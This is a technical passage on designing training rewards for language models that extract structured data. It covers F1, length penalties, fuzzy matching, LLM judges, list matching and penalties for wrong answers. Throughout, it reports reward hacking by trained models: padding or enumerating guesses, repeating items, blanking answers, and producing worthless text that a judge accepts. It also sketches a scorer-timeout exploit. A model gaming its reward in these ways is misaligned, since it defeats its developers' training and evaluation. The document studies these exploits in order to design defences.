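Training experiments have produced conflicting results on whether F1 or exact match is the better reward. *R1-Searcher* got its best results with F1. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on similar questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on exact match answered 42.2% correctly, against 39.1% for one trained on F1, which had learned to withhold answers. The exact-match model even had the higher F1 score, 0.496 against 0.471. Neither result settles which rule better describes a good answer, because the outcome also depends on training stability.

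### Why a length penalty failed

If rewarding recall encourages long answers, an obvious remedy is to penalize length. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MASKSEARCH*. They trained models to fill in gaps in Wikipedia passages using a search tool, and then to answer questions that require several searches. Half of the reward was for following the format and half was for the answer, and they compared three ways of scoring the answer.

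The first was word recall. The model padded its answers with irrelevant information and they became much longer, while their quality, as graded by a language model, fell well below that of the other two methods. The second method subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|y^*|},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the answer and |*y**| is the length of the reference. Answers became much shorter, but the model began to list possible answers within the allowed length. Instead of a formula, the third method used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score whether the answer agreed with the reference as 0 or 1. This beat plain recall by 34.71 points and the penalised version by 19.48.

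The model lists many guesses because the formula penalizes an answer only when it is more than eight times as long as the reference. Below that length the logarithm is negative, and the formula replaces negative values with zero. A model can therefore name eight provinces without penalty and earn the full 1.0 if one of them is right. With a four-word reference, it can use up to 32 words for guesses.

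The penalty grows slowly after that, reaching 0.2 at 16 times the reference length and its maximum of 0.8 at 128 times. The list of all 34 provinces loses about 0.42 and still earns 0.58, while a model that names one wrong province earns nothing. Because the penalty is capped, an answer that contains the reference earns at least 0.2 however long it is, so a model that copies out a whole article containing the reference scores higher than one that gives a single wrong answer.

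A stricter setting, with the penalty starting at the length of the reference, would have reduced the score for the list of 34 to 0.20. But "Helmand province" would also have lost 0.2, as would an answer that names two provinces, because length alone doesn't show whether extra words are padding, a guess or a fuller form of the right name.

The judge's lead may be inflated. Wu and colleagues graded the trained models with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, apparently the same one that had supplied the winning reward, and a model trained to satisfy one judge should do well when that judge grades the test. The evidence of padding and enumeration is easier to trust because both are visible in the answers.

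### Edit distance and overlapping spans

Edit distance allows for misspellings that nobody has put in an alias table. The usual version is the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other. A program can convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

*LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data, gives a wrong string partial credit in proportion to its similarity to the correct one, and subtracts marks if the two are drastically different. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts a fuzzy match when the similarity reaches 0.8.

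In the province field, edit similarity can score a wrong province above a misspelling of the right one. "Paktya" is one edit from "Paktia", with a similarity of 0.83. Paktika, a different province next to Paktia, is also one edit away, but its similarity is 0.86 because its name is a letter longer. No threshold can therefore accept the misspelling and reject the wrong province. An alias table avoids this problem. Edit similarity works even less well for dates. "2011-12-20" and "2011-02-20" are ten months apart but have a similarity of 0.90 because they differ by only one character.

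Fuzzy matching libraries can also be more lenient than they look. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank and counts a value as correct if its "token set ratio" with a reference is above 80%. This Python package function ignores word order, allows partial matches, and returns 100% if all the words of one text appear in the other. It would therefore accept both the list of 34 provinces and a single word from a long reference. That may do little harm when the bank evaluates a system that has never trained on the measure, but as a training reward it would have the weaknesses of substring credit in both directions.

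*SCRIBES* (2025), on extracting data from web pages, found that an F1 score based on matching characters followed roughly the same trend across models as one based on a language model's judgments. This supports using character matching, which takes less compute, to compare existing models. It is weaker evidence for using character matching as a reward, because training favours the outputs that character matching scores too highly.

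When the answer is a passage from the source, people often disagree about where it should begin and end. The Jaccard score suits this case. If the reference is "improvised explosive device" and the model includes the word "an" before it, the score is 3/4. Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, used this as one part of a reward for extracting entities from scientific papers:

$$R_{\text{span}} = \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{j=1}^{N_e} \operatorname{Jaccard}(\text{output}_j, \text{reference}_j)$$

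The average covers only the *N*ₑ entities that the program matched. A model that reports one easy entity with perfect boundaries and omits nineteen others gets 1.0 from this term. The complete reward also includes an F1 score over all entities, which penalizes the omissions, but a designer who borrowed only the span term would lose that penalty.

### Numbers and dates

A scoring program should convert numbers and dates to a common form before comparing them, so that "56,000" matches "56000", "1,472 kilometres" matches "1472 km", and "20 Feb 2011" matches "2011-02-20". *LLMStructBench* gives only partial credit when a model writes the text "42" where the reference has the number 42. This penalty makes sense if other software will read the record and needs a number, but it doesn't measure whether the model understood the source.

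The converter can introduce a loophole. If it accepts any matching number in the field, "1 2 3 4" earns full marks whenever the correct answer is 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is the same problem as substring credit. The converter should accept only fields with exactly one number.

Measured or calculated quantities also need a tolerance. The standard rule accepts an output *x* if it lies within a fixed fraction ε of the reference *x**:

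$$|x - x^*| \le \varepsilon\,|x^*|$$

In Dariani and colleagues' chemistry answers, 57% of the numerical values matched the stored ones exactly, but 92% were within 1%, so strict matching mostly penalized rounding. A reward that included a check for the exact digits was the least stable of the F1-based rewards they tried.

The same 1% tolerance is far too wide for a year. One per cent of 2011 is about 20, so the rule would accept anything from 1991 to 2031, which covers ISAF's entire existence. A tolerance should match the precision of the quantity in the source and be narrow enough that a model can't hit the accepted range while ignoring the source. Counts of people need no tolerance. If a release reports that two insurgents died, an answer of 1 is a different claim rather than a rounding error.

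*Extract-0* gives graded credit instead, using the relative difference for numbers and the distance in time for dates. The relative difference is undefined when the reference is 0, as it is for the number captured in the Helmand record, so the program needs a special case. Even a small tolerance for dates can reward the wrong behaviour. If most releases come out the day after the operation, a one-day tolerance would give full marks to a model that copies the publication date instead of extracting the date of the operation.

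### A language model as judge

None of these formulas works well when a correct answer can take many forms. Wan and colleagues list correct answers that scored an F1 of zero, including "Autocrat" where the reference was "one person". A language model can compare the meanings. The program gives it the reference and the output, often with the question, and converts its judgment into a reward of 0 or 1. The designer can add rules for each field. In the German central bank's system, the rules specify which subtypes of a financial instrument count as equivalent, and have the model ignore scanning errors and differences between singular and plural.

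Wan and colleagues add to the evidence from *MASKSEARCH* that judges make better rewards. When they replaced F1 with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, their search agents became much more accurate. A stronger Gemini model graded the tests, so a shared bias could explain some of the gain. But GPT-5 Nano, from a different company, worked about as well when used as the training judge. The two Gemini models agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. When the researchers checked the 28 disagreements by hand, the cheaper model was wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13.

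Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested strict rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of right answers. The researchers then sent only the rejected answers to a judge. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with rules alone.

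Next they trained a judge specifically for this job, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. The model learned to produce text that solved nothing but that the judge accepted, and the best average score in that run was 55.6. Running the rules first does not prevent this, because a meaningless output fails the rules and then goes to the judge.

Other researchers have found judges that accept empty or generic answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the weakness persists even when judges use more computation, but that adding suitable examples to a judge's training data reduces it considerably. Acceptance rates vary widely between judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 mathematics problems. One judge released in 2026 accepted a single symbol as the answer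 to 84.7% of them. xVerify, a much smaller model that gives verdicts without written reasoning, accepted no kind of worthless answer on more than 0.4% of the problems.

A weakness in the judge matters only if the model being trained finds it. Lyu and colleagues estimated this risk by multiplying how often the model produces a worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited its judge, the answer with the highest product was the first to take over. Ranking answers by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first to take over in only 6 of those runs.

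In these experiments, the model on its own produced worthless answers that the judge accepted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted examples in its earlier training data. Three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. With planted examples, the model exploited the judge only on hard questions, where such an answer is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. A designer should therefore worry most about the judge on fields that the model usually gets wrong.

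Blocking the answer that a model has exploited is a poor defence. When Lyu and colleagues did this, a different answer took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had. Structured outputs allow a better defence because the designer knows roughly what belongs in each field. Before calling the judge, the program can reject a blank, a value without letters or digits, or twenty words in a field for a person's name. These checks won't stop a plausible wrong answer, but they remove most of the outputs that no honest attempt would produce.

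### Choosing a rule for each field

Ferguson and colleagues attach a scoring rule to every field in a record's specification. They suggest exact matching for identifiers and counts, a tolerance of 0.1% for amounts of money, and a judge for free text. They designed this scheme for evaluation, and the choices below adapt it for training, where a model has thousands of chances to find wrong answers that a rule accepts.

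| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identifier or code | Exact match |
| Value from a closed list, such as a province | Alias table, then exact match |
| Count | Convert to a number, then exact match |
| Measured or calculated quantity | Convert units, then a tolerance based on the source's precision |
| Date | Convert to a calendar date, then exact match |
| Name from an open set, such as a person | List of accepted forms first, then a judge for the rest |
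| Passage from the source | Word Jaccard, if the passage really occurs in the source |
| Free text | Judge, after checks on length and form |

For most fields, the best rule is the strictest one that accepts nearly all correct answers. A designer can find it by starting with exact match, running the untrained model on a few hundred inputs and reading the values the rule rejects. If many rejected values are correct, they usually suggest a narrow fix, such as adding a few aliases or improving the date converter. Edit distance and substring credit take less work to set up, but they also accept values that nobody has looked at.

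## Scoring lists

When a record has one province field, it is clear which two values to compare. This is less clear with a list, because the model can report items in any order, omit some, repeat others and invent more. The scoring program has to match reported items with correct ones and decide how to score any unmatched items. If it handles either step badly, a model can earn credit by repeating items or listing every candidate.

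### Matching and dividing

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the similarity between every reported item and every correct item, on a scale from 0 to 1, using whichever rule suits the items.
2. Find the best one-to-one matching, which is the set of pairs with the highest total similarity in which no item appears twice.
3. Add up the similarities of the matched pairs.
4. Divide the sum by a number that grows when the model reports surplus items.

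Suppose the press-release record has a field for seized items. The reference contains "machine gun" and "machine gun ammunition belts", and the model reports three items. Word Jaccard gives these similarities:

| Reported item | "machine gun" | "machine gun ammunition belts" |
|---|---|---|
| machine gun ammunition | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ammunition belts | 0 | 0.50 |
| radio | 0 | 0 |

The first reported item, "machine gun ammunition", is most similar to the longer reference item. If the program pairs those two, "ammunition belts" has nothing left to match and the total is 0.75. If it pairs "machine gun ammunition" with "machine gun" instead, "ammunition belts" can match the longer reference item, and the total rises to 1.17.

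With three items, a person can check every pairing. For longer lists, programs use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the best total without trying them all. *Perception-R1* (2025) used it to compute rewards for a model that counts and detects objects in images. Some object detectors are trained with the same kind of matching. *MDS-DETR* (2026) explains that this training treats every unmatched prediction as background, which discourages duplicate detections.

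The fourth step has several versions. If *S* is the sum of the matched similarities, *m* the number of reported items and *n* the number of correct ones, the common choices are

$$\frac{S}{\max(m, n)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2S}{m + n}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{S}{m + n - S}$$

The seized items score 0.39, 0.47 and 0.30 respectively. Without the radio they would score 0.58, 0.58 and 0.41.

*Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) used the first version to train a model that counts doors, capacitors and other symbols. A model that misses one door and counts an unrelated symbol still gives the right total, so rewarding only the total would not penalize the mistake. Li, Yang and Xu therefore asked the model for a box around each symbol, matched the boxes one to one with the correct ones, added up the overlaps and divided by the larger of the two counts. On drawings with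 annotated boxes, this score and the score for the total had equal weight. The box score was zero if the number of boxes differed from the stated total.

Training with the full reward raised the share of exactly correct totals from 49.3% to 54.3%, and the average overlap of the boxes from 8.9% to 35.8%. Ordinary supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, raised the overlap only to 16.5% and lowered the share of correct totals to 46.4%. The full reward also included a recount on enlarged parts of the drawing and a small penalty for length, so matching may not account for all of the improvement.

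### What goes wrong without each step

Without one-to-one matching, a program may compare each reported item with its closest correct item, and a repeated item then earns credit every time. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) addressed this problem in machine translation, where it scores a translation by comparing it with human ones. In the paper's example, the output is the word "the" seven times, and the human translation is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output appears in the human translation, so its ordinary precision is 7/7. BLEU limits the credit for each word to the number of times it appears in a reference translation, which is called clipping. The reference contains "the" twice, so the output scores 2/7. For items that either match exactly or not at all, clipping gives the same count as one-to-one matching.

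Clipping does not penalize omissions. The output "of the" has perfect precision against a sixteen-word translation that contains both words. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a penalty for short outputs. For two words against sixteen, the penalty is e⁻⁷, or about 0.001. Papineni and colleagues avoided recall because they had several human translations of each sentence. If one has "always", another "invariably" and a third "perpetually", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" has the highest recall. Recall against a list of correct items has the same problem if the list contains two names for the same thing, so a designer should merge aliases before counting.

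A simpler way to handle repeats is to delete them before scoring, so that they neither raise nor lower the score. Dariani and colleagues tried two F1 rewards for their chemistry agent, one that ignored repeated tool names and one that counted repeated calls as errors. The choice mattered little there because only about 1% of calls reused a tool under either reward. Deletion is less reliable when a model can vary the wording, because "Marja" and "Marja district" are different strings. With one-to-one matching, only one of them can be matched to the correct item.

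If the program divides only by the number of correct items, surplus items don't lower the score. Dariani and colleagues' recall reward led the agent to call tools until its budget ran out. Tool recall rose from 86% to 98%, but precision fell from 85% to 20%. About half of the calls were to a tool the agent had already used. These repeats neither raised nor lowered the reward, so the agent had no reason to avoid them.

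*HOI-R1* (2025), on detecting which people in an image are interacting with which objects, divides its box reward by the number of interactions in the reference. The stated reason is that one-to-one matching can never produce more pairs than that. Dividing this way keeps the box reward from exceeding 1, but it doesn't penalize surplus boxes. The label reward divides by the larger of the predicted and reference counts and removes each label from the reference once the model has used it, so surplus answers still lower the total reward.

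Weak matches are a problem when unrelated items are somewhat similar by chance, as pieces of text usually are. Suppose a reference has ten items and a model reports ten wrong ones, each with a similarity of 0.3 to a different correct item. Dividing by the larger count gives 0.30, the same score as for a model that reports three items perfectly and nothing else. Under F1, an extra item raises the score if it adds more to *S* than half the current F1. A list that scores 0.40 therefore gains from any item whose similarity to an unmatched correct item is above 0.20.

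*Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to estimate how much credit weak matches can earn. The researchers trained models to write scripts that extract facts from web pages as triples of subject, relation and value. They scored the same matched pairs by character similarity and by asking a language model whether each pair really matched. With scripts written by GPT-4o, F1 was 44.5 using character similarity and 24.4 using the language model judge. Since both scores used the same pairs, the gap comes from partial credit for pairs that the judge rejected. Triples from one page often share a long subject, such as the title of a company filing, so two of them can look similar even if the relation and value are both wrong.

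Training still worked despite the loophole. Liu and colleagues used the character score as the reward, and their 32-billion-parameter model reached a judged F1 of 28.1. The same model without this training scored 19.4, even with worked examples and several attempts.

A threshold removes most of this accidental credit. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robotics tasks, keeps only matched pairs above a minimum overlap, then combines the F1 of those pairs with a measure of how well they overlap. But it applies the threshold after matching, which can discard a good pair. Suppose a model draws boxes A and B, and the correct boxes are X and Y. A overlaps X by 0.90 and Y by 0.45, while B overlaps X by 0.48 and Y not at all. The matching with the highest total overlap, 0.93, pairs A with Y and B with X. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects both pairs, so A gets no credit even though it nearly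 matches X. Setting every overlap below the threshold to zero before matching avoids this, because the highest total is then 0.90, from pairing A with X.

### Greedy matching

Exact matching can be slow on very long lists because the running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the list length. During training, Liu and colleagues replaced exact matching with a greedy rule, which sorts all possible pairs from most to least similar and accepts each pair unless one of its items is already matched. They describe this approach as "fast, albeit sub-optimal".

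On the seized items, the greedy rule first accepts the pair with a similarity of 0.75 and then finds nothing else worth matching, so it misses the better total of 1.17. The greedy total is always at least half the best total, because each accepted pair blocks at most two pairs of the best matching, and neither is more similar than the accepted pair.

Greedy matching can also give a better answer a lower reward, which is a more awkward problem for training. Suppose the model had written "machine gun rounds" instead of "machine gun ammunition". That phrase's similarity to the longer reference item would be only 0.40, so the greedy rule would pair it with "machine gun" and reach the total of 1.17. If the model replaces "rounds" with the reference's word, "ammunition", the greedy total falls to 0.75. The greedy rule therefore fails the test that correcting an error should raise the reward. Exact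 matching avoids this problem because raising one similarity can never lower the best total.

Liu and colleagues also stopped the calculation after 60 seconds. If time ran out, the program assumed that the remaining items would match as well as those it had already paired. This inflates the score, because the greedy rule accepts the best pairs first. For example, suppose 100 reported triples and 100 correct ones form ten perfect pairs and ninety pairs worth 0.2 each. The true total is 28, for an F1 of 0.28. If the calculation stops after the ten perfect pairs, the program treats the other ninety as perfect too, and the projected F1 is 1.0. A model could learn to exploit this by writing lists so long that the scorer runs out of time.

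Counting unmatched items as zero after a timeout, or rejecting any list above a fixed length, would be safer. Most designers can avoid the greedy approximation, because exact matching of a few hundred items takes well under a second on an ordinary computer, and the greedy rule still has to compute a similarity for every pair.

### Three correct districts out of twelve

Suppose a release reports an operation in three districts, Marja, Nad Ali and Sangin, but names twelve districts in total because it also describes other operations that week. The table compares three answers. The score in the last column is the number of right items minus the number of wrong ones.

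| Answer | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Right items / larger count | +1 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marja, Nad Ali | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +2 |
| All twelve districts | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −6 |
| Marja, Marja, Marja | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1 |

These figures assume one-to-one matching. If every repeat counted as a new match, the last answer would score 1.00 in the first four columns and +3 in the fifth, the same as a perfect answer.

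Recall ranks the list of twelve first. The other rewards all rank the two correct districts first but differ on the rest. One-to-one matching counts a repeat as a wrong item, so the bottom row also gives the scores for an honest but poor answer with one right district and two wrong ones. Under F1, that answer scores 0.33, less than the 0.40 for copying every district in the release. Jaccard ranks the two in the same order. A model that is bad at finding the right districts could therefore score higher by copying every district.

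F1 gives a low score to a list of every district in the country, but here the release has narrowed the candidates to twelve, so listing them all is penalized less. The designer should therefore estimate the risk by counting the candidates in a typical input.

Dividing the number of correct items by the length of the longer list, whether that is the answer or the reference, puts the poor answer back above the list of twelve. However, adding wrong items doesn't lower the score until the answer is longer than the reference. A model that reports Marja and Nad Ali can add a wrong third district and still score 0.67, whereas under F1 its score falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The model isn't given the reference's length, but it may learn to always list three districts because most releases have about three correct ones.

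The last column penalizes both habits. Every wrong item costs a full point, however long the list already is. Under F1, the first wrong item added to the three correct ones costs 0.14 and the ninth only 0.03, so a model that has already listed too many items has little reason to stop. The drawback of the point system is that an empty list earns 0, which is better than any list with more wrong items than right ones. A weak model may learn to report nothing. (How sure a model must be before an item is worth adding depends on these prices, which the next section works out.)

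### Too many boxes, then too few

Shen and colleagues, whose object detector learned to report every category in its prompt, measured the effect of a surplus penalty. Their prompts asked for the objects in an image but included one to three descriptions borrowed from other images, so some of the requested objects were absent. The first reward was mean average precision. Average precision for a category is calculated by going down its list of boxes, measuring precision at each correct box, and averaging the results. Mean average precision is the mean of these values across categories.

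The scoring tool skipped absent categories, so boxes for them did not lower the score. Wrong boxes that come after the last correct one also don't lower average precision, because it measures precision only at correct boxes. The model's answers grew much longer during training, especially without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The remedy was to multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows:

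$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of correct boxes in the reference}}{\text{number of reported boxes}}\right) \times \text{mean average precision}$$

An output with twelve boxes when the reference has three now earns at most a quarter of its original reward. Multiplying recall by the same factor would give exactly the number of correct items divided by the larger of the two counts.

Shen and colleagues tested the models on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and listed all 80 of its categories in every prompt. They also used OVDEval, a harder test that covers things like logos, landmarks and objects in a given position.

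| Model (3 billion parameters) | COCO score | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
| Supervised training | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.50 |
| Reward: mean average precision | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| Same reward with the factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |

The extra boxes did not improve recall on COCO, which stayed at about 33%. With the factor, the model began to reason about which requested objects were present before drawing any boxes, and both precision and recall rose.

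Shen and colleagues note that the factor can make a model too cautious and slightly reduce recall. In their results, recall rose at all three model sizes, but by less than precision. With the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0 and recall from 47.6 to 48.7. Their version of COCO left out categories with more than ten boxes. Caution probably lowers recall most in crowded images, so this test may understate the problem.

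Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, worked on exactly those images, some with hundreds of objects. Their starting model tended to miss objects, so they made omissions more expensive than surplus boxes:

$$R = -(\text{missed objects} + 0.3 \times \text{surplus boxes})$$

A box counts as correct if it has a one-to-one match with an overlap above 0.5, and every duplicate counts as surplus. A penalty of 0.3 for surplus boxes worked better than heavier ones and was enough to almost stop the trained model from drawing duplicates. The researchers no longer needed the filter that detection systems normally use to delete them. They also tried F1 and a reward that gave more credit for closer overlap, but neither consistently improved results.

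Chaybouti and colleagues found another cause of short lists in the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length. When two outputs have the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets a larger update, which pushes the model towards shorter answers. A complete list for a crowded image could exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one was about a tenth as long. They divided by a fixed constant instead of the length. A designer whose model omits too many items should check this setting before reducing the penalty for surplus items.

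*AffectGPT-RL* compared three penalties of different strengths for the long lists of emotion words its model had learned to write. Each penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of words reported, *m*, and the number in the reference, *n*. The factor is 1 when *m* ≤ *n*. The last two columns show the factor for a three-word reference.

| Factor when *m* > *n* | One surplus word | Nine surplus words |
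|---|---|---|
| 1 / (*m* − *n* + 1) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *n* / *m* | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| log *n* / log *m* | 0.79 | 0.44 |

All three stopped the overlong answers. The strictest also caused the reward to deteriorate during training, so the paper recommends the other two, one of which is the ratio that Shen and colleagues used. The test score was slightly higher without a penalty (68.39, against 67.60 to 68.05 with one), but the test used the same metric that had encouraged long lists. The table does not show that the logarithmic factor, otherwise the gentlest penalty, becomes the harshest when the reference contains one word. Log *n* is then 0, so a single surplus word cancels the entire reward. A designer who uses this factor needs a separate rule for one-item lists.

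### Lists scored by a language model

Some lists contain arguments or criticisms, which a program cannot easily compare. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to critique two answers and pick the better one. A model can guess the winner without a sound critique, so the training also rewarded agreement with a critique written by a person. Another language model extracted the arguments from both critiques and measured their overlap.

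They first used recall, which had been the most accurate measure they tried on 49 hand-labelled examples. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, using recall gave the correct judgment for 94% of critiques, compared with 86% for F1 over the same arguments. When they trained on recall, however, the model wrote too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance fell even as the reward rose. They could not have predicted this from accuracy on a fixed set of examples, because no model had written those critiques to maximize recall.

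F1 fixed the surplus, but in longer runs the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its answers became very long and the reward for critiques rose, while the reward for picking the better answer fell. With one-to-one matching, repeats would have lowered F1. If the human critique makes three points and the model makes one of them three times, it should score 0.33, like the repeated Marja. A language model asked for an F1 score may not do this matching, and if it credits every repeat, the score is 1.0. Such faulty scoring is the most likely explanation for the repetition, although the experiments also involved a model trained to predict the reward, which may have had weaknesses of its own.

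Wang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the scoring model first checks for repeated arguments. A more dependable method would be to ask the model only which points match, and use ordinary code to enforce one-to-one matching and do the division. This takes more work, since the model has to return a list of pairs instead of a single number, but a person can then inspect the pairs when the reward rises suspiciously.

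*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses a related problem in training with rubrics, which are checklists of points that a good answer should contain. The usual reward is a form of recall, the share of points covered, and models gamed it. The paper adds a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be factually correct and necessary, with necessity measured against the rubric.

Both conditions matter because a rubric isn't a complete list of true statements. If the program treated everything outside it as false, it would penalize correct additions as errors. Reference lists for extraction can be incomplete too. If an annotator overlooked Sangin, a model that finds it loses credit under every surplus penalty in this section and learns to leave such districts out. Before setting the penalty, the designer should read a sample of the untrained model's surplus items and count how many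 are correct.

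## Pricing blanks, wrong values and grades of nearly right

A surplus penalty sets how sure a model must be before an extra item is worth reporting. Any field the model could leave blank also raises the question of how sure it must be before filling it in. Exam designers have dealt with this question for about a century, since candidates also guess when guessing raises their expected score.

### When a guess is worth making

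Suppose a right value earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong value loses *c*. If the model's value is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

This is more than the 0 for a blank when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

| Penalty *c* | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*k*. It breaks even when the penalty *c* for a wrong answer satisfies *c*/(1 + *c*) = 1/*k*, which gives *c* = 1/(*k* − 1), or 0.25 for five options. Examiners call setting the penalty at this level formula scoring. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* that a blind guesser with five options averages 0.20 per question with no penalty, 0 with a penalty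 of 0.25, and −0.60 with a penalty of 1.

Blind guesses in extraction are usually more accurate than uniform ones. With 34 provinces, the formula gives a penalty of only 0.03. But under the invented rates from earlier, a model that always writes the most common province is right in 20% of records, and the penalty must be 0.25 to make that guess worthless.

The same threshold applies to adding an item to a list. If each right item earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, a district is worth adding only when it is more likely right than wrong. For the release that named twelve districts, three of them correct, copying all twelve earns 3 − 9*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each wrong item, so any penalty above 1/3 makes this worse than an empty list. In object detection, Chaybouti and colleagues penalized a missed object by 1 and a surplus box by 0.3, so a box was worth drawing if it had more than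 about a 23% chance of being right (0.3/1.3).

Under F1, the confidence threshold for adding an item varies with the list's current score and is about half of it. A model whose list scores 0.9 should add only items it is at least 45% sure of, while one whose list scores 0.2 gains from adding any item it is more than 10% sure of. F1 therefore encourages guessing most in the models that are worst at the task.

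### What a penalty changes during training

A penalty for wrong values has no effect on a model that never leaves a blank. Pink and colleagues simulated exams in which every candidate answers every question, and set the pass mark at the same level of knowledge under each rule. The same candidates passed under all three rules, because each score is a linear function of the number of right answers. GRPO also cancels linear changes to the reward, so if every record in a group fills in all five fields, a uniform penalty of any size leaves the advantages unchanged. A designer who adds a penalty should tell the model that it may leave a field blank, and check that the untrained model sometimes does.

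Once blanks appear, the penalty for wrong values gives blanks a higher advantage than wrong values. Suppose four outputs for a single field are one right value, two wrong values and a blank. Without a penalty, the blank and the wrong values each get an advantage of −0.58. With a penalty of 1, the right value gets +1.51, the blank +0.30 and the wrong values −0.90 each. Only a third of the attempted answers were right, which is below the 50% threshold, so training makes the blank more likely.

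Even a small penalty can have a large effect, however. If three outputs are wrong and one is blank, the blank gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 0.01, the same as a lone correct answer would get. A weak model that can't solve many of its inputs may therefore learn to always leave the field blank. In a record with several fields, differences in the other fields dilute the effect.

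A penalty also changes how much a field counts. The gap between a right and a wrong value is 1 + *c*, so a field with a penalty of 4 has five times the weight of one without a penalty. A designer can avoid this by subtracting *t* from the reward for any answer, right or wrong. A right value then scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t*, and a blank 0. The model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, and the gap between right and wrong is always 1.

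### How the nursing exam marks several answers

The NCLEX, the exam that licenses nurses in the United States, changed from all-or-nothing marking to partial credit in 2023. Dickison (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX (NGN) Forum*, explained the reasons on behalf of the council that runs the exam. Some of the new questions are grids with 15 boxes to tick or leave empty, and giving no marks because of a single slip would be hard to defend as fair. Muntean and Betts (2026), in *Clinical Judgment Assessment*, add that the old rule grouped candidates who recognised one or two of three important signs with those who recognised none.

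The new exam uses three rules, depending on what the candidate may do.

| Type of question | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tick as many as apply | +1 for each right tick, −1 for each wrong one, minimum 0 | For countries in North America, ticking France, Mexico and Canada earns 1 of 3 |
| Tick a stated number | +1 for each right tick, no penalty | The same three ticks earn 2 of 3 |
| Linked answers | One mark for the pair, if both parts are right | "Egypt" with the wrong capital earns 0 |

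The second rule needs no penalty because the candidate can't tick every option. An extraction reward could use the same rule only if the model were told how many items to report, which would give away part of the answer. *Response Strategies for Next-Generation NCLEX Item Types* (Babcock, Brunnert and Jimenez, 2023) describes a three-part version of the third rule. In a question of the form "do A and B because of C", a candidate gets half the credit for each correct action, but only if C is right. The two-part rule could suit a record that pairs districts with casualty counts, since a count attached to the wrong district is of little use.

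According to a teaching handout from the University of Maryland School of Nursing (2021), the first rule subtracts a point for each wrong selection to stop students gaming the system by selecting everything. If three of six options are right, selecting all six earns 3 − 3 = 0. If four are right, it earns 4 − 2 = 2 of a possible 4. When *t* of *k* options are right, selecting everything earns no credit only if the penalty per wrong option is at least *t*/(*k* − *t*), so a penalty of 1 is enough only when no more than half the options are right.

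Muntean and Betts report that the standard error of the exam's scores fell by about 20% after the change, although the exam also got new kinds of question and a different length. According to Dickison, partial credit yields three to four times as much information per question in the new case studies. Both results are about how well marks separate candidates who already differ in ability, so they don't show that the marking rule would be a good target for training.

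### A floor at zero brings guessing back

The minimum of 0 in the first rule weakens the penalty. If a model is 40% sure of a value and the penalty is 1, answering without the minimum earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model should leave a blank. With the minimum, a wrong value loses nothing, so answering earns +0.4 on average and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Williams and Betts (2025), in *Future Enhancement*, describe the same rule for the REx-PN, a Canadian exam for practical nurses. A candidate who ticks one right option and two wrong ones totals −1, which the rule raises to 0. The table shows the rule's effect for a candidate who knows nothing and ticks at random among six options, three of them right.

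| Random ticks | Average without a floor | Average with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
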